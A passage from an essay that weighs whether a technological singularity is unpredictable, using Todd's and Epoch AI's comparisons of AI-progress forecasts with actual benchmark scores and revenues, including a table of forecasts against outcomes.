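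A reader replied that Szabo had picked things that people predict rather well. Shares have risen over the long run, with occasional crashes, and climate scientists argue about a few degrees of warming, not a million. After the singularity, the reader wrote, we can't say whether there will be any humans. The distinction is fair, because Szabo's examples are unpredictable in detail but stable in outline, while Vinge's claim is about the outline. But outlines have been hard to foresee before. In 1440, for example, hardly anyone expected a society in which most people could read.

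AI is a more recent example. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on political events, were furthest behind, along with the general public. AI researchers did somewhat better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a survey from December 2024, more than a thousand of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which it did in less than two years. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

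| Forecast | Expected by the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on the FrontierMath benchmark | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters, combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In 1993 Vinge wrote that the singularity might still be "a great surprise and a greater unknown" when it came. Todd's figures concern the surprise, because they show that people can badly misjudge how soon something will happen even when they know what it is. Nearly all of these forecasts were about work by human researchers using tools they understood fairly well.

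Some recent forecasts of AI progress have also been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their one bad miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and the best score was 82%. Todd also found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027, a scenario that many readers considered extreme. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or national income so far. With so many forecasters, some were bound to come close, but it was much harder to know beforehand which ones to believe.

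Todd could also explain afterwards why he had been wrong. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he assumed a trend halfway between the old one and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

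Past changes have often been hard to predict but possible to explain afterwards. People in 1440 didn't foresee mass literacy, for example, but their descendants can explain how it came about. The future after the singularity would be less understandable in a new way only if people could neither anticipate what superhuman minds will do nor follow the explanation afterwards. Forecasters would then be unable to improve the way Todd did.
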